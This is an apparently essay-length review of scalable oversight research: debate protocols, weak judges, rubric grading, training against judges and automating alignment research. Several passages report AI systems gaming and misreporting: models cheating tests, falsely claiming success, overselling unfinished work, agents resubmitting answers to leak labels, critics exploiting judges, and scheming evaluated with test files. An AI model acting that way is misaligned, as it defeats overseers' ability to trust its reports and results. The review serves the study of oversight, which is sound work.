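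The sum of the six ratings predicted the recruits' later performance much better than the old interviews had, though far from perfectly. To Kahneman's surprise, the score that interviewers gave with their eyes closed did just as well as the sum. So intuition was useful after the interviewers had made the separate ratings, though it had been nearly worthless without them. Later research on hiring has generally found that structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones. There is much less direct evidence about decisions such as buying a company, which are rare and whose results depend on many other things.

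A formula sometimes also does better than a person at the last step, combining the separate judgements. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study by Hillel Einhorn, who found that decomposition predicted the survival time of patients with Hodgkin's disease better than overall judgements did. But researchers could check those predictions against how long the patients lived, and they can use such records to work out which ratings matter in a formula. Nobody has records of many cities choosing between the same two transit systems, with a correct answer for each. A rubric that awards fixed points for cost, speed and access would still give a total, but somebody would have to choose the points without such records.

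The army interviews are encouraging evidence for rating traits separately, but the same interviewer gave all six scores. Before closing their eyes, the interviewer had spent about an hour with the recruit and heard every answer behind those scores. Someone at the top of a tree of helpers would have only the scores. They could ask for more detail, and for a single recruit they could read the whole file, which would probably be enough. But the proposals for supervising very capable AI are meant for tasks with too much material for any one person to read.

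## Whether human or AI judgement can replace a proof checker

The army interviewers' scores for sociability were useful even though no program could have checked them. If decomposition only requires parts that are easier to judge than the whole, people could check those parts, as Lean checks the steps of a formal proof.

### Human judgement as a noisy source

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts from tasks such as drafting a long contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions and only people can judge whether a passage means what it should. The paper treats human judgement as an oracle, a computer science term for a source that answers questions without showing how it reached its answers. Because people may disagree about a question, the oracle answers yes with a certain probability.

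In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. An AI system, Alice, has to find the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws and combine the rest. For each study, Alice must state the probability that a person would call it flawed. Suppose she leaves one out and puts that probability at 75 per cent. A second system, Bob, follows every step and may stop the process at any of them. If he stops it here, human raters judge whether this study is flawed, without having to read the rest of the analysis. Alice wins if close to 75 per cent of them say it is, and otherwise Bob wins.

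Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of questions for the raters need not grow with the length of the analysis. It grows instead with K², where K measures how sensitive the result is. If the probability of a yes changes by at most δ on every question, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kδ. Without such a condition, Alice might reverse the answer by shifting the probability at each of 1,000 steps by a tenth of a percentage point, a change too small for any rater to detect.

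The guarantee covers how the number of answers grows, but the number itself can be enormous. With K = 1, the protocol as printed needs about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step, though a practical version could presumably use far fewer. Alice must also write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time.

A more serious limitation is that the raters' answers are the standard of correctness. If three quarters of them see a flaw that isn't there, Alice wins by predicting their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do about an oracle that is wrong on some questions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most schemes for supervising AI assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. The caffeine protocol doesn't assume that people agree, but it still assumes that they are right on the whole. Most people who see only the words about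 "kids" and "brats" will think of teenagers, and adding more raters won't correct that mistake.

For exactly defined computations, there are theorems that let a weak checker verify the work of a single, far more powerful system. Those theorems fail once the computation can query an oracle, so the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses two competing systems instead. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since presented protocols that need only one system, even with an oracle.

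### Errors that nobody can find

A debate that examines only one disputed claim spares Alice from writing everything out, but it gives her a way to cheat. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false. A quick test tells Bob that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. He could soon find that 59 is a factor of 30,031, but no published method finds the factors of Alice's number in a reasonable time. He therefore knows that she is wrong but can't tell which of her ten claims is false.

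In the new protocol, Bob doesn't have to say which range contains the factor. He says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and gives each range a 90 per cent chance of containing none. Alice must then choose a range and say whether his estimate for it is too high or too low. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points out. If she splits that range into ten again, his new estimates will probably be about one point out. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains very little. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

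Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't gain by attacking, with little more computation than she uses. This holds only if each claim splits into only a few parts, because their bound on Bob's work grows roughly eightfold with each extra part.

The same freedom lets Bob cheat when Alice is right. Suppose she offers a proof with 100 steps, all correct. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. He therefore gives each step a 99% chance of being correct, which is only one percentage point too low, but he is completely wrong about the conclusion.

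The protocol therefore works for Alice only if her argument is stable. Let z be the list of true answers to her subclaims, z′ a list of answers that may contain mistakes, and C the rule that gets the conclusion from the answers. The argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each answer in z′ is wrong with probability at most ε,

P[C(z′) ≠ C(z)] ≤ ρε.

Small doubts about the parts must add up to only a small doubt about the whole. In the 100-step proof, a 1 per cent doubt about each step is enough to overturn the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with asking whether most studies find that a drug works, in a case where two thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to remove that majority, so Bob would have to give each of them a 25 per cent chance of being flawed, and ρ is 4.

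The value of ρ also determines how much training the method takes. If an argument splits three times, the trainers need on the order of ρ³ debates before they get a useful signal. That is about 64 debates when ρ is 4 and about a million when ρ is 100.

### Which arguments are stable

The same calculation can be applied to some simplified arguments about history, policy and ethics.

| Conclusion | What would overturn it | ρ |
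|---|---|---|
| A letter is a forgery (six reasons, of which any three are enough) | Any four reasons failing | 1.5 |
| Most studies favour a drug (two thirds do) | A quarter of the favourable studies failing | 4 |
| An act is wrong, because none of 20 possible exceptions applies | Any one exception | 20 |
| At least half of 100 equally important considerations favour a tram (51 do) | Any two of the 51 failing | 25.5 |
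| A theorem holds (100 steps, all needed) | Any one step failing | 100 |

Human or AI judgement works well for arguments with plenty of independent support but poorly for close decisions. Mistakes in close decisions often do little harm, because two transit designs that are hard to rank, for example, are probably about equally good. Moral rules with many exceptions are a bigger problem. One well-known exception, such as bluffing in poker, is easy to handle, but a long list of conditions that must all hold is like a proof, because a mistake about any one of them can make the conclusion wrong.

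The method needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, and Bob can still defeat false ones. A mathematician whose proof is rejected can look for another, but a city that rejects every argument for a tram is deciding not to build one.

The definition also assumes that the rule C is already known. If the question is what most studies found, C only has to count. But there is no rule that everyone accepts for choosing between pushing a boulder onto Charlie and letting two people die, so ρ is undefined for that choice.

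Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that in future debates, Lean might check the mathematical claims while debate settles those that rest on noisy evidence. On this view, human judgement is least able to replace a checker in mathematics, which is fairly good news for anyone who wants to use decomposition on empirical questions.

### One good objection

These theorems assume that the AI systems have learned to play the game very well. In most experiments, researchers have instead just instructed existing models to debate, and measured whether a weaker judge gets more answers right afterwards. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this with nine sets of two-choice questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In the reading tasks, where only the debaters could see the passage, all but the weakest judge did better after a debate than with the question alone. In another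 group of tasks, which included school mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and debate helped slightly or not at all.

Debate helped more with reading than with the group of tasks that included mathematics, but judges did best when they could read the passage themselves. The debaters probably helped mostly by quoting from it. This is useful when a text is too long to read, but it isn't evidence that debate helps anyone follow difficult reasoning.

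Kenton and colleagues also examined 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 about logic, the judge's own reasoning errors led to the wrong verdict, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. In six of the 12 about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer. Lean would avoid both problems because it wouldn't make those reasoning errors and it checks formal statements, which aren't ambiguous.

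Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a weaker judge even though nothing is hidden from it. They used competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. A stronger model proposed an answer and defended it. In the debates, a critic then agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

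Two conditions separated the successful pairs from the unsuccessful ones. The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of taking it on trust. In the successful pairs, judges had done their own checking in at least 91 per cent of the correct debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In one unsuccessful pair, the rate fell from 67–82 per cent without a critic to 16–31 per cent with one. There were only five pairs, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

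Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal changed hardly any verdicts. This fits poorly with the idea that debate works by narrowing the dispute, step by step, to a small claim. The judges mostly needed one concrete objection, such as an input for which the program gives the wrong output. Such an input may be hard to find, but it is relatively easy for a judge to check.

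That advantage depends on the problem having an exact specification. A critic of a transit plan can object that it serves the outer districts badly because the journey takes 50 minutes. The judge can confirm the time but must still decide whether it is bad enough to reject the plan. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will help with fuzzier tasks by turning a vague verdict into smaller objections, but they didn't test this.

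Judges may do better if the models they are judging cooperate instead of debating. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models that disagreed on expert-level questions look for the crux of their disagreement, and let each adopt the other's answer if persuaded (*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*). Weaker judges were then right 62.1 per cent of the time, against 49.2 per cent after a standard debate in which neither model could concede.

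The improvement has a drawback, because when the models agree, the judge mostly accepts what they agree on. Jiang and colleagues prove that accuracy then depends mainly on the models and very little on the judge. They assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, which a supervisor of a very capable system can't take for granted.

### Contested facts and moral dilemmas

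People seem to benefit from debate on questions that many of them initially get wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade masks block less than surgical ones, before and after an exchange with AI systems. In some sessions two models argued opposite sides, and in others a single AI adviser argued for one side, which was the wrong side about half the time.

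*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar trial on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic.

| Accuracy of human judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
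|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both trials, but a single adviser did not help in either. In the COVID-19 trial, people with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with one adviser. Sceptics also did better after debates, but their advantage over sceptics with one adviser was small enough to be due to chance.

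These gains are real, but a judge who is right 57.6 per cent of the time on questions with two answers does little better than guessing. In the second trial, a weighted vote of several people raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though that fall could be due to chance. When panels of similar AI judges discussed a case, minorities with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities with the wrong answer switched to the right one. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern.

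The claims in both trials were unfamiliar or controversial, but the researchers could look up the answer to each. In an earlier experiment, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, the same group (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, which had no such answers. They first recorded which side each model favoured. Then they described to the model a judge who would probably disagree with it, such as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice, and let the model choose a side to defend.

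The models tended to choose the side that would suit the judge. They were more persuasive when they defended their own view, which mildly supports the hope that honest debaters have an advantage. But when another model compared their arguments directly, it rated the ones *against* their own view as better, especially for clarity and relevance.

This experiment comes closest to ethics of them all, but it can't establish whether debate leads judges to better answers, because there is no list of right answers to compare the judges' answers with. Researchers could instead compare a judge's verdict with the one the same person reaches after weeks of study, which is roughly what HCH is supposed to predict, but none of these experiments did that.

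### Scoring by rubric

Researchers can list in advance what a good answer should contain, instead of asking a judge whether the answer is good. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. A criterion might be that the reply includes advice to call an ambulance. Each criterion a reply meets adds or subtracts points, and the score is the total divided by the maximum possible. In PaperBench, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Its rubrics divide this work into a tree of 8,316 items. A grader marks each item separately, and the marks are combined using fixed weights.

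Language models do most of the marking. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, PaperBench's grader scored 0.83 against human experts. HealthBench's scored 0.71 against physicians, about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. So people disagree even about whether a reply meets a single written criterion. The graders also had an advantage that helpers in a tree lack, because experts who knew the whole case, including the 20 papers' own authors, had already decided which questions to ask.

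A weighted sum has the weakness that Kagan found in moral arguments. A reply can earn most of its points for being clear, kind and thorough, and still recommend a fatal dose. The people who write the scoring criteria can set a large penalty for that mistake, but only if they think of it beforehand.

In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI compared two ways of using rubrics to train a model. In one, a judge marked each criterion separately and a fixed formula added up the marks. In the other, the judge saw all the criteria together and gave a single overall score. Training with the overall score worked somewhat better. This fits the results of Kahneman's army interviews and suggests that a list of criteria is most useful as preparation for a judgement, in which case one judge again has to consider the whole answer.

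### Training against a judge

A judge that is usually right may be good enough to mark an answer once. It is less suitable for training, because a model rewarded for every answer the judge accepts will learn which wrong answers the judge accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured this on mathematics problems with known answers. They compared three sources of reward for training a model: a weaker model acting as judge, the same judge after it had read a critic's objections, and a program that compared the final answer with the key.

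Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent with the judge alone, 74.7 per cent with the critic and 77.3 per cent with the program, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge and the program. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas with the judge alone it fell while the judge approved more answers. This steadiness may be worth more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because people who train a model on a task without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

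The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs its objections kept getting longer, until it was winning on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting objections to 150 words, although they acknowledge that a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. They could tell that the limit worked because they had the answer key. Someone training a model to write transit plans would have no answer key, so they would see the critic win and might conclude that the plans were bad.

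A false argument gains no such advantage from length when a proof assistant checks it. A proof assistant also rejects a proof until every step is there, whereas a human judge has to notice that something is missing before rejecting it. The prover-estimator theorem shows why this is useful. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors later found and fixed. The acknowledgements thank Lean "for refusing to buy" Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

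## How much of alignment research resembles mathematics

The prover-estimator theorem is a result in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. A proof assistant can check every step of a proof like this, but not whether stability is the right thing to require of an argument, or whether the theorem gives anyone a good reason to trust a particular AI system. Alignment researchers have to answer both kinds of question, and only the kind a proof assistant can check resembles mathematics.

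### Five kinds of work

The table compares five kinds of alignment research on the properties that make formal proofs easy to divide.

| Work | Exact statement | Complete list of what the answer depends on | Mechanical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Yes | Yes, in a formal proof | Yes |
| Writing code for an experiment | Mostly | Partly | Partly, by running tests |
| Interpreting the results | Rarely | No | No |
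| Choosing what to work on | No | No | No |
| Judging whether a system is safe | Roughly, as a probability | No | No |

Even for theorems, somebody first has to choose the definitions. Researchers have proposed exact definitions of an agent, for example, and once they settle on one, they can delegate the proofs. But they must still judge whether the definition covers the systems that worry them. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that this judgment and the choice of research directions are now the main bottleneck, because AI is quickly taking over the technical work.

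Experiment code can seem almost as precise as a proof because a researcher can specify what a program should compute and then test it, but such tests can miss flaws in the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues give an example. Suppose an AI agent writes an evaluation for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective, and saves it in a file called scheming_test.py. If the model under test can see the file name, it may behave well only because it can tell what the test is for. The code would run correctly, but the result would be very weak evidence about whether the model schemes, and nobody would have thought to list the file name among the things the result depended on.

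Interpreting results is harder to specify. If a model lies in 2 per cent of test conversations, two experts could easily disagree about whether that is reassuring, because the answer depends on what it lied about, how closely the conversations resemble real use, and whether the model recognised the test. Judging whether a system is safe depends on many such interpretations. Almost anything researchers learn about the model could change their conclusion, even one that looks exact, such as "a 1 per cent chance that this model is scheming".

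Jan Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude now writes almost all of his team's research code, and that decisions based on taste take up very little of their research time. This is compatible with Africa's view. If such decisions take 5 per cent of the hours and AI does everything else instantly, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of 20, and people then spend all their time on those decisions. Hours are also a poor measure of importance. A committee may spend one afternoon deciding whether to approve a drug that took ten years to develop, but patients won't get the drug unless the committee approves it.

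### From proxies to a verdict on safety

The main argument of Bowkis and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, is about this final verdict. They consider a plan in which AI agents do alignment research on their own successors. Each generation helps to estimate the probability that the next one isn't scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the next generation takes over and does the same for the one after it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work, the plan could end with people confidently using a dangerous system.

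Their argument starts from the fact that researchers can't directly measure the safety of a very advanced system, because they would have to give it a real opportunity to cause serious harm and see whether it did. So researchers study proxies, such as tests of honesty, signals inside the network, and weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. However exact a proxy is, somebody must still judge how strongly a good result on it supports the claim that the new system is safe.

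People are often bad at this kind of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. They gave it up only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Alignment researchers can't rely on later experiments to correct them, because the first clear sign that they were too optimistic might be a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues, like Wentworth, are worried about an error that nobody notices in time.

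Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make such errors harder to find. Agents trained on human approval, like any model trained against a judge, will tend to keep the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't, and they produce more work than anyone can read carefully. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) also describes AI systems that oversell sloppy or unfinished work, mostly on large and difficult tasks that are hard to check. Many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch, but that may change as the tasks get harder.

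Splitting the question of whether a new AI system is scheming into smaller questions can still leave some that require judgement. One such question is how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the new system. A wrong answer can invalidate every safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

Somebody then has to recombine the answers. In a safety assessment, unlike a deductive argument, each answer is a probability, and how to combine them depends on whether the same mistake could affect several of them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight schemes have no satisfactory way to deal with this.

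### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave.

Suppose each of ten papers reports a test that a safe system always passes and a scheming system passes half the time. Each pass then doubles the odds that the system is safe. If we initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, the tests are independent, and the system passes all ten, the odds that it is safe are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. The chance that it is scheming is then 1/1,025, or about 0.1 per cent.

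Now suppose that the tests work only if the shared theory is true. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is false, in which case any system passes all of them. A safe system still passes all ten tests for certain. A scheming system passes all ten with a probability of

0.8 × (1/1,024) + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.201.

The ten papers together therefore favour safety by only about 5 to 1 (1/0.201). The chance that the system is scheming is about 17 per cent (0.201/1.201).

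| Number of papers | Chance of scheming if the tests are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the doubtful theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | practically zero | 17% |

Writing more papers of the same kind hardly helps, even though this is what AI agents can do most easily. Testing the theory would help more. If researchers could reduce the chance that it is false from 20 to 5 per cent, the ten papers would leave about a 5 per cent chance of scheming. Basing five of the ten papers on an unrelated but equally doubtful theory would have about the same effect.

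Ten helpers could each read one paper and correctly report that the paper favours safety 2 to 1 if its theory is right. Somebody who doesn't know that all ten answers depend on the same theory could then wrongly multiply them together. Mathematicians avoid this error by stating their assumptions. Many published theorems list the Riemann hypothesis as a condition, so anyone who uses ten of them can see that they all depend on it. AI safety papers may not mention a theory that everyone in the field takes for granted.

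The ten papers may look like the fibres of Peirce's cable, but they would all break at once.

Helpers could look for shared assumptions by comparing the papers in pairs, but that can miss connections too. Suppose we toss two coins. Paper A is wrong if the first lands heads, paper B is wrong if the second lands heads, and paper C is wrong if the coins land differently. Knowing whether one paper is wrong doesn't help us predict whether either of the others is. But if we know whether two of them are wrong, we can work out whether the third is. Somebody who compares only pairs would wrongly conclude that the papers are independent.

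The connections between alignment papers can also change after the papers are written, which can't happen to a valid step in a proof. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed systems couldn't do this becomes unreliable at the same time.

Prover-estimator debate avoids part of the problem, because its stability condition covers mistakes that happen together. But it requires a known rule for combining the answers, and here the rule is in doubt. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could borrow methods from engineers who draw networks showing which evidence depends on what. AI agents might also condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. An agent could instead pick out the most important papers, but people would then have to trust its choice.

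Decomposition can still be useful. Bowkis and colleagues call it an open question how often the parts of alignment research are easier to judge than the whole. In the example, "Do these ten tests depend on the same theory?" is probably an easier question than "Is the system safe?", and a helper with access to all ten papers could try to answer it, but only if someone thinks to ask.

### Empirical and conceptual research

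Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful, partly because he sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they mostly check whether a number has improved. In what he calls normal science, which includes mathematics, physics and biology, they rely on experiments or formal methods. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, they can only think about the work and argue about it. Einstein's theory of relativity changed how people think about space and time, but it doesn't count as conceptual in this sense because physicists could test its predictions.

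If Carlsmith is right, a lot of alignment research has good ways of telling whether work is sound, even though it is much less exact than mathematics. It also has some advantages over other sciences. Alignment researchers can look at every part of an AI model and run experiments at the speed of a computer, while neuroscientists have limited access to a living brain.

This is a good argument for automating the research, but it doesn't show that people could divide the research among helpers who each see only a small piece. Biologists can judge an experiment in their field without being able to split that judgement among people who know no biology. Carlsmith himself doubts how far decomposition can go. He thinks a giant team of average online workers would struggle to assess new research in string theory, even if they split the task into many parts and listened to AI systems debate it.

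His plan is to automate the empirical work first, then use it to find out which methods of oversight work on conceptual questions. He suggests experiments such as these:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reproduce them.
- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, and see whether people who miss them at first can find them with help.
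- Simulate a small civilisation, have AI systems argue about which policies would work there, and then run the simulation to see who was right.

The simulation would give researchers an answer to check against, which they rarely have for policy questions. They could use it to see how a new tram line affects journey times in the simulated city, but not to settle how much priority the real city should give its outer districts.

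Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system as good as the best human alignment researchers without relying on major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he agrees that a case for that system's safety would be at least partly conceptual, because it requires combining very different kinds of evidence into one risk estimate. He also points out that mistakes in the safety case may do far more harm than mistakes elsewhere. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance after trusting a flawed safety case.

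Leike has the same intermediate goal. He argues in *Alignment is not solved* that people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence directly. They can still read and understand the work of a model at that level. He also has some evidence of progress. In automated audits, where one AI system tries to make another misbehave, Anthropic's models became much better aligned over six months in 2025.

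For fuzzier work, Leike suggests writing detailed marking criteria and revising them until they are hard to exploit. Even without good taste, agents could also try many ideas, keep the interesting results and replicate the best ones many times. Replication should work well against flukes, but it would not help with the ten papers, because a scheming system that passed the tests only because the theory behind them was false would pass every time.

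### Agents on tasks with a score

AI agents already do very well on alignment problems that come with a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

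(trained student − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher).

For example, if the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student would reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a student that reaches 70 per cent has recovered half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

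The agents had separate workspaces but shared their code and findings. They did much better when each started with a different broad direction, because otherwise they converged on a few ideas. This division of labour succeeded, but each agent knew the whole problem.

Earlier trials of the system, which Wen and colleagues describe as preliminary, suggest that splitting the research more strictly would have made it worse. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence, from proposing an idea to planning, coding and running the experiment, did worse than agents that organised their own work, because they had to run full experiments before they could do a small test of the assumption behind an idea. Agents also did better when they could browse all the shared findings than when they had to search by keyword, since they came across useful results that they wouldn't have known to look for. Byrnes's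 helper, who presents a report and leaves the meeting, can't come across results in this way.

The results were weaker outside the original task. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another worked on mathematics and failed on programming. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect they implemented it badly.

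Some agents also found ways to get a high score without learning anything about how to supervise a stronger model, even though the score was exactly defined. The researchers had not predicted any of these methods. Agents changed their answer to one question, resubmitted everything and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On the programming data, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they needed neither the weak teacher nor the strong student.

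In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended this approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattering users by agreeing with them. For each kind, five agents had up to 48 hours to find a training method that improved a small model's scores on several public tests. For all ten kinds, the best-scoring methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times the size.

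Experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a fairer comparison, agents started from a human idea in 30 new runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The human ideas made no clear difference. This is some evidence against Africa's view that people are still needed to choose directions, but the agents chose only how to improve a score that people had already picked.

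Chen and colleagues argue that such work is relatively safe to automate because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, measures whether a method works. But people first had to decide that the benchmark was a good measure of deception, which they did by inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate test.

People also had to choose a check for side effects, and the one they chose was fairly loose. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but they passed because the drops were within the statistical margin of error. The check could reliably detect a very large drop but not a moderate one.

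*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the paper with a narrower title, acknowledges that the results may not extend to open-ended research. A new kind of misbehaviour has no benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve. The experiments also didn't test whether agents can decide what a set of benchmark results implies about a system's safety, or notice that ten results depend on the same assumption.

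### From mathematics to judgement

If people can't score judgement reliably, perhaps they can train models on tasks they *can* score, such as mathematics, and hope that good judgement follows. Whether this works is a separate question from whether judgement can be decomposed. If a teacher who studied mathematics became better at marking essays, that wouldn't mean essays can be marked one sentence at a time. People would also have less need to decompose judgement the better such training worked.

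Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a model only on mathematics problems, in two ways. With reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, its average score rose from 28 to 54 per cent on mathematics and from 30 to about 51 on other reasoning tasks, such as programming and medical questions. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, it rose from 46 to 53. When the model instead learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions, its scores on that last group fell to 29 per cent or lower. Training on mathematics can therefore carry over to other work, depending on the kind of training. The researchers marked all of these tasks for accuracy, so none was very fuzzy.

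Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary conversation, which has no single right answer, as well as mathematics in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies learned from mathematics problems, and a program checked their answers. Others learned from chat requests, and a reward model (a model trained to predict which replies people prefer) scored their replies. The chat score in the table is based on how often another AI model preferred the trained model's replies to a reference model's, after correcting for length.

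| Training | Mathematics score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation a great deal, but less than half as much as training on chat did. Training on 46 times as many checkable questions, from a range of subjects, didn't close the gap, and the model reached only 30.3. But chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did.

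Chat is a fuzzy task, but people can usually recognise a helpful reply, so it was possible to train a reward model on their preferences. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about writing. When models do well on such tasks, the best explanation may be that people gave them reliable feedback on similar ones. Nobody can give equally reliable feedback on whether a safety assessment has missed a shared assumption, so Yin and colleagues' more successful method can't be used for that.

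Testing models on tasks that are easy to score may also make them look better at fuzzy work than they are, because such tasks are also good to train on. *Benchmarking Real Work* makes this point and reports, with only anecdotal evidence, that models seem to do worse on tasks people mark by hand. Leike's team made no progress on hard fuzzy tasks, and his best guess is that the ones with known answers don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a judge reason can't improve the results. If he is right, the problem may lie partly with the tasks researchers have been using.

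Researchers could directly test whether training transfers to the difficult task if they could grade that task, but then they wouldn't need to rely on transfer. Suppose they want a model to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest, and they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the model can become excellent at predicting their results without learning how to design a better test.

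Carlsmith suggests working up through levels of difficulty. Researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on problems that are too hard for them to check. This is reasonable if the hardest problems differ from the easier ones only in difficulty. The argument is less convincing when the model is trained on mathematics and then used to judge whether an AI system is safe, because those tasks differ in much more than difficulty.

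Decomposition could still have a smaller role here. Bowkis and colleagues note that an oversight scheme could test whether a model has learned good judgement from easier tasks, without supervising all its work. People could then spend months on a few safety assessments, trace what each piece of evidence depends on, and compare their conclusions with the model's. This would make a slow and expensive scheme much more practical, but people would still have to combine the evidence correctly themselves.
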